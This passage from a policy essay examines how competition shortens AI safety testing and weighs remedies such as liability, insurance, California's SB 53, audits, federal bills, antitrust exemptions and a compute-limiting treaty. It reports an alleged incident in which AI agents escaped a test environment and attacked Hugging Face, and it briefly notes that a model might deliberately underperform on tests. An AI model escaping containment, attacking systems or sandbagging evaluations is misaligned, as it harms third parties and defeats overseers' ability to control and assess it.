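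Suppose half of all models get one week of testing and half get 26. Averaged over both groups, testers miss each of three flaws 46% of the time. If the misses were independent, testers would miss all three flaws in about 10% of models. In this example they miss all three in 34%, because the three searches on a given model all get the same amount of time.

Separate specialists on biology, hacking and deception could each report a higher risk without realising that the same decision had caused all three increases.

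### Studying what happens after a rival's launch

None of these calculations show that competition shortens tests. Researchers could check this by looking at how testing changes when a rival launches a strong new model.

Economists call this an event study. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does something similar for AI, using the start of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software. One part of the study compares outside security researchers who had worked more on those organisations' code with those who had worked less. It measures this exposure well before the comparison begins, because researchers selected just after an unusually productive few months would seem to decline whatever happened.

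A study of AI companies would need the same precaution. Before the study period, researchers would rate how closely each company's products compete with each rival's, for instance by counting the customers who use both. They would then examine models that were already being prepared for release when a rival launched something new. The best measure would be the difference between the testing time the company had planned before the rival's launch and the time it actually allowed. This comparison would account for some models needing more testing than others.

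Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies planned 20 working days of testing for each model, but models facing a close rival's launch got 14 and models with no such launch got 18. Companies in the second group cut two days for reasons unrelated to a rival's launch, so the estimated effect of the launch is four of the six days cut in the first group.

The researchers would need:

- dated test plans and every later change to them
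- the hours that staff and outside testers actually worked, and how many of those staff moved to other projects
- the date when each company learned of its rival's launch, which may be earlier than the public date
- the dates and contents of system cards
- records of models that the company delayed or never released

Without the last item, the study would miss the most cautious decisions, such as OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

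Public data cover far too few models for this measurement. If testing times typically vary by 10 working days from model to model, researchers would need about 98 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-day effect. The public list that miclchen compiled has 13 entries in the table given earlier. If comparing each model with its own plan reduced the variation to four days, 16 models per group would be enough if the models were independent. Models from the same company are not fully independent, so the true number would be higher. Only the companies, or auditors with access to their files, have those plans.

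### What could mislead the study

Several other things could change testing times around a launch:

- **Better tools.** Automation shortens tests over time whether or not a rival launches anything. Comparing models tested in the same months helps with this.
- **Shared shocks.** An event such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can make every company more careful at once.
- **Reverse timing.** A rival may launch early because it has heard that the company is about to release a model. The shorter test could then have caused the launch.
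- **No unaffected group.** With only a few frontier developers, a major launch puts pressure on all of them. If the comparison group also cuts its tests, the study will underestimate the effect.
- **New information.** A rival's launch can reveal that a danger is more serious than people thought, or show how to test for it faster.

Safety warnings, like launches, can lead competitors to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a model in which a company warns the public about a danger and its competitor takes the warning as a sign of technical progress, then decides whether to speed up. The paper's example is an April announcement in which Anthropic combined a safety warning with its model's benchmark results. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, and its chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's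 programme had been running since February, so the expansion may have had nothing to do with the warning. Researchers should still record warnings separately from launches, because otherwise they might attribute a competitor's reaction to a launch when it was a response to a warning.

Fernández Domingos and Han found weak evidence that players in their experiment were more likely to take risks after falling behind. The study could also test whether this holds for companies. If it does, those behind their rivals should cut more testing after a launch than those still ahead.

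The study could find no effect even if competition is harmful. Companies may already plan short tests because they always expect a rival to launch something soon, in which case one more launch would change little. The study would measure the effect of a sudden increase in pressure, whereas Ord's button would remove the pressure altogether.

### Indicators and how companies could game them

Regulators and auditors may want a measure they can track before such a study exists. But any measure that affects a company's reputation gives the company a reason to improve its score without improving safety.

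| Indicator | What a rise or fall might show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Working days that outsiders had with the final model | Pressure on the schedule | Grant a month of access but cap usage, or change the model afterwards |
| Share of planned tests completed | Corners cut late in the process | Plan fewer tests |
| Staff hours spent on safety testing | Priorities under pressure | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
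| Days between a release and its system card | Rushed reporting | Publish a thin card on time |
| Changes to safety thresholds soon after a rival's launch | Standards that follow rivals | Write thresholds too vague to need changing |
| Share of planted flaws that testers find | Quality of the tests | Plant easy flaws, or tell the testers what to look for |
| Written warnings that managers left unresolved at release | Indifference | Discourage staff from putting warnings in writing |

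Some of these measures are harder to game when they are used in pairs. A company can complete all of its planned tests by planning only a few, but an auditor who also sees the plan will notice that it has shrunk. An outside group could choose the planted flaws and keep them secret from both the company and its testers.

More disclosure doesn't always mean less pressure. If warnings advertise a company's progress, a company in a close race may publish more of them to impress investors. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, companies with advanced systems make some of their reports confidentially when they can, and rivals then react much less to each public warning. An auditor who counted only public warnings would see disclosure fall, even though the regulator might be receiving more reports.

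The count of unresolved warnings is the only indicator in the table that directly addresses indifference, and it is probably the easiest to manipulate. A manager can reduce it to zero by asking worried engineers to phone instead of emailing. A sudden drop in written warnings just before a major release is therefore a reason for an auditor to interview the engineers.

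## Remedies and the evidence for them

Governments can make AI developers pay for the harm they cause, punish them for concealing dangers, or hold them all to the same rules. No country has applied any of these remedies to frontier AI for long enough to show that they prevent disasters. The evidence comes mostly from other industries, formal models and the first year of a Californian law.

### Making developers pay for harm

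A company that must pay for harm to outsiders has a reason to prevent it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half if each lab takes into account all the danger its own research creates, even though the labs still compete for the same prize.

On 15 November 2026, California sued OpenAI to make it pay for the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state has yet to prove the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from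 their test environment.

Courts usually act after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $500 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance, saving the public $2.5 billion a year on average. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution saves it $0.25 billion a year.

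Compulsory insurance could correct this, if the premium depends on how careful the company is.

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the company each year | Worth $2 billion to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.25 billion | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that matches the risk | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Full cover, with the same premium whatever it does | Nothing | No |

The last row is an example of what economists call moral hazard. Insurance has made things worse because the company no longer has even its own $50 billion at stake.

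### When insurers make companies safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they did not. Successful insurers inspected their customers, charged careless ones more, refused to cover the worst and paid for safety research. Others underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Competition can therefore cause a race to the bottom among insurers too.

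Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, since companies already lose business when their products injure buyers. Trout therefore proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with a single specialised insurer. Trout would also ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because the company still bears the risk.

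Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, meaning its customers own it. If five developers owned equal shares of a mutual that paid out $10 billion for an accident, each would lose $2 billion no matter which of them caused it, so each would have a reason to demand inspections of the other four.

The main objection is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. An insurer could charge according to testing time or protection against theft, but it would be guessing how much each affects the risk. Real policies would also cover far less than $500 billion, which would weaken the incentive. Neither lawsuits nor insurance can deter developers from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from compulsory cover, though it did not fund the research.

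### What California's reporting law missed

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law makes companies produce evidence that can guide later rules, because legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed.

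California's SB 53 was meant to collect evidence of incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, an analysis by the California State Assembly shows. In the final text, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Pho adds that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, calls that choice a mistake.

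Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters. If, hypothetically, one in every 100 escaped models injured somebody, a regulator that heard only about injuries would miss the other 99 escapes.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine for one violation of those duties cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. European fines can be far larger.

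| Rules | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

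Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the broader objection that the law sets no minimum safety standards, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. CalMatters (2025) adds that the public sees only part of what companies report to the state.

California's main enforcement action against a frontier developer has relied on older laws. The state began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The title page of the November complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on the case. Broad laws like these can cover conduct that a narrow reporting rule misses,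 but companies cannot easily tell in advance what the laws forbid.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

A reporting duty does little good if managers never hear of a problem or decide to conceal it. *SB 53* therefore bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for such reports.

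The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, who may include outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes weakened safeguards critics had wanted. The law defines a catastrophic danger as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A warning like the one Robbie Miller sent at Uber, about cars that might hit a pedestrian, would not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might protect an employee who reported a breach of some other rule.

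Nobody has yet shown that SB 53's whistleblower protection leads to more warnings. The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who described their fears about unreleased models in November 2026 spoke anonymously to a journalist, and SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the press. They may have doubted that the law would protect them, or thought publicity would achieve more.

Outside audits do not depend on an employee being willing to speak up. The best evidence for them in AI is METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which found that the public version made the company's monitoring look stronger than it was. The main objection is that a company can choose a lenient auditor or give a strict one too little information. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring annual independent audits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the auditors would check whether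 a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases). Accountability is essential because competition between inspectors rewards leniency when the customer wants a pass. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from an industry levy. Khan observes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government inspectors might do the work faster and more independently than a new private profession.

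### The bills before Congress

A licence requirement stops a careless company from gaining an advantage by releasing a model early, because every company has to meet the same conditions. Members of Congress had put forward three major bills of this general kind by early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

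| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside each company |
| **Main condition for release** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
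| **Limits on speed** | No | No | The regulator may require them |

The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that fits the break-in at Hugging Face. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November.

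None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though earlier drafts would have. One of these, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft from September combined a power to block unsafe models with a similar override (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal testing methods exist, neither state nor federal rules will work until those methods are ready.

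The leading companies disagree about how much power the evaluator should have. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the government would test every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to stop or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Several studies of American drug approvals linked those made just before a deadline to later safety problems, which gives some reason to worry about deadlines for AI testing. The FDA at least has to make a decision, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let a developer proceed without a completed test, and so would reward it for answering the evaluator's questions slowly.

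Government oversight can continue after a model's release. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order might have helped during a two-day attack if anyone had known whose model was responsible, but it would not stop copies running on other people's computers.

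Officials could also use their power over approval to put political pressure on companies. The Defense Department has already punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of its models, and an official who could block a model could demand such uses in return for approval. Published standards and a right of appeal would make this harder, though a company that needs approval several times a year may be reluctant to challenge the regulator.

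### Rules on speed and rules on safety work

Most proposals require more safety work but don't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe stays above 50% if companies only spend more on safety, and most of the improvement comes from adding a common rule on speed. No government has tried such a rule, so this evidence depends on the model's assumptions.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could instead limit the inputs to development or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

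Each of these limits has a weakness. A regulator can count chips, but a company with better methods can advance without buying more. Test scores are more relevant, but a company could keep its scores low by testing badly, and a model might deliberately underperform. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Under the draft's wording, companies would also specify their own bounds, so the strictness of the rule would depend on the regulator who reviews those bounds.

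Timing may be the larger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Anthropic released major models about nine weeks apart in late 2025 and early 2026. At that pace, it could release eight more before those measures took effect.

### Letting rivals cooperate without forming a cartel

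Companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how these rules could apply to AI developers. The legal risk depends on what the companies do together.

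| Cooperation | Likely legal difficulty |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Slight, if they exchange only safety findings |
| Telling each other about accidents | Moderate, if the reports reveal product plans |
| Agreeing to pause at a danger threshold | Serious, because a pause limits output |

AI companies that agree to pause development may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe work. The court held that the society could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a very similar argument for a pause.

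In 2024, the federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on when rivals may work together. Felstead suggests that the agencies issue new guidance or that Congress create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that companies can carry out without fear of prosecution. Existing laws on joint research and information sharing could serve as models.

How much difference an antitrust exemption would make is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without one. Anthropic asked the government for guidance in 2024, so the worry is evidently real, but companies also have commercial reasons not to pause and lose nothing by citing antitrust law. If Congress passed an exemption and no company then proposed a joint pause, that would suggest the law had not been the main obstacle.

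An antitrust exemption could also hide an ordinary cartel, because executives who meet to discuss how long to delay their models might discuss prices too. Congress could exempt only agreements that companies register with the government, publish and renew regularly. A law that orders every company to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because companies could obey it without a private agreement.

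### A treaty that limits training

National laws cannot bind foreign rivals, so researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until someone can build it safely. People could still use existing models.

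The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would apply to new models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows.

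To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would track new chips from the factory and monitor whether their owners were running old models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make.

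However, a much smaller project could break the limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a hundred of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to find small, hidden clusters as well as the large data centres visible from space.

Better methods would also make the limit on computing less effective each year. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds annually, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that needs 27 times as much computing today. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. This is probably its weakest part, because ideas don't require a factory or power supply that inspectors could monitor, and scientists would be giving up a freedom they value.

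Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would forgo some useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments might also misuse their new powers. States that refused to take part could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects, which could start the kind of conflict the treaty is supposed to prevent.

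The alternatives also have limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that the political will was missing. The incident channel the two governments set up in September 2026 is a far smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

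### Remedies that can backfire

In the formal models, openness reduces racing if it shows that a rival is not speeding up, but can increase racing if it shows that the rival is close behind. A regulator could therefore publish whether each company is following the rules but keep the companies' test scores confidential. The public would then have to trust the regulator, as it already has to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic withheld.

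Mergers leave fewer companies in the race, which reduces the danger in most of the models. But a merger also pools computing power, which can speed up the development of dangerous systems, and the merged company would have more power over customers and politicians. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Felstead, contains a milder version of this remedy, a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to human-level AI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, so the promise may never apply.

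In Gan's model, publishing research openly removes any lead worth racing for, whereas the draft treaty would restrict publication to avoid helping everyone advance. Safety research is better suited to sharing. Trout points out that companies do too little of it partly because rivals benefit without paying. A fund that every developer had to pay into would solve that problem, but methods for making a model obey its users also tend to make it more useful, which gives developers a reason to race to improve it.

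### What the remedies cost

An approval process that delays dangerous models can also delay useful ones. If a new model would help doctors diagnose a disease, a six-month wait for approval harms patients who will never know it could have helped them. Regulators tend to hear more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they postpone, so an approval system may become too cautious about ordinary products. Requiring approval for only the most capable models reduces the harm from delay.

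Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.25% at one that earns $20 billion. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it approaches the frontier. Exempting smaller companies solves this for a while, but the California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that their models may also pose catastrophic risks one day. A government could pay for the tests instead, which would protect competition at the taxpayer's expense.

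National security can be a reason for or against a slowdown. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a law halves the American companies' speed, their lead disappears after a year. But a thief who copies an American model can erase the lead overnight. Slowing down to protect models from theft may therefore preserve more of the lead than it loses, and it would also keep the models away from criminals.
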